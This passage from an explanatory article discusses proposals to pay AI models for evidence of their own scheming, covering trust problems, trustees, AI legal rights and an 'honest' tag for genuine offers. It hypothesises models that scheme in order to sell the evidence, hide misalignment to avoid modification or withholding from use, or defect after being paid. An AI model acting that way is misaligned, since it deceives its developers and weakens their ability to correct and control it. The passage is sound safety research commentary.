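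Paying for evidence of misconduct could encourage misconduct. As Transformer points out, a model offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence that it had schemed might decide to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. A developer could limit the offer to past behavior, but this would help only if models didn't expect another offer later. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, adds that a model that reveals its misalignment may prompt its developer to modify it or withhold it from use. The payment would have to make up for that loss too.

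Humans may also refuse to pay. A model can't sue, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Researchers also often deceive models in tests, so even a genuine offer may look like another test. Giving the money to independent trustees in advance is a strong safeguard, since the developer then can't keep it by breaking its word. The model must still trust the trustees, and Redwood Research concedes that legally binding them to the model's interests might be hard. Salib would go further and let AI systems own property and make contracts. Pan thinks such rights would make deals easier to enforce but are not strictly necessary.

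Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research and two collaborators at Forethought have proposed that developers mark genuine offers with an "honest" tag so that models can recognize them. Developers could still use deception in tests that don't carry the tag, and would compensate models they had deceived. A single false use of the tag could make models distrust it everywhere.

A developer can avoid much of this doubt by paying as soon as a model delivers work that people can check. But if the model has already received the whole payment, it has no payment left to lose by defecting on its last day.
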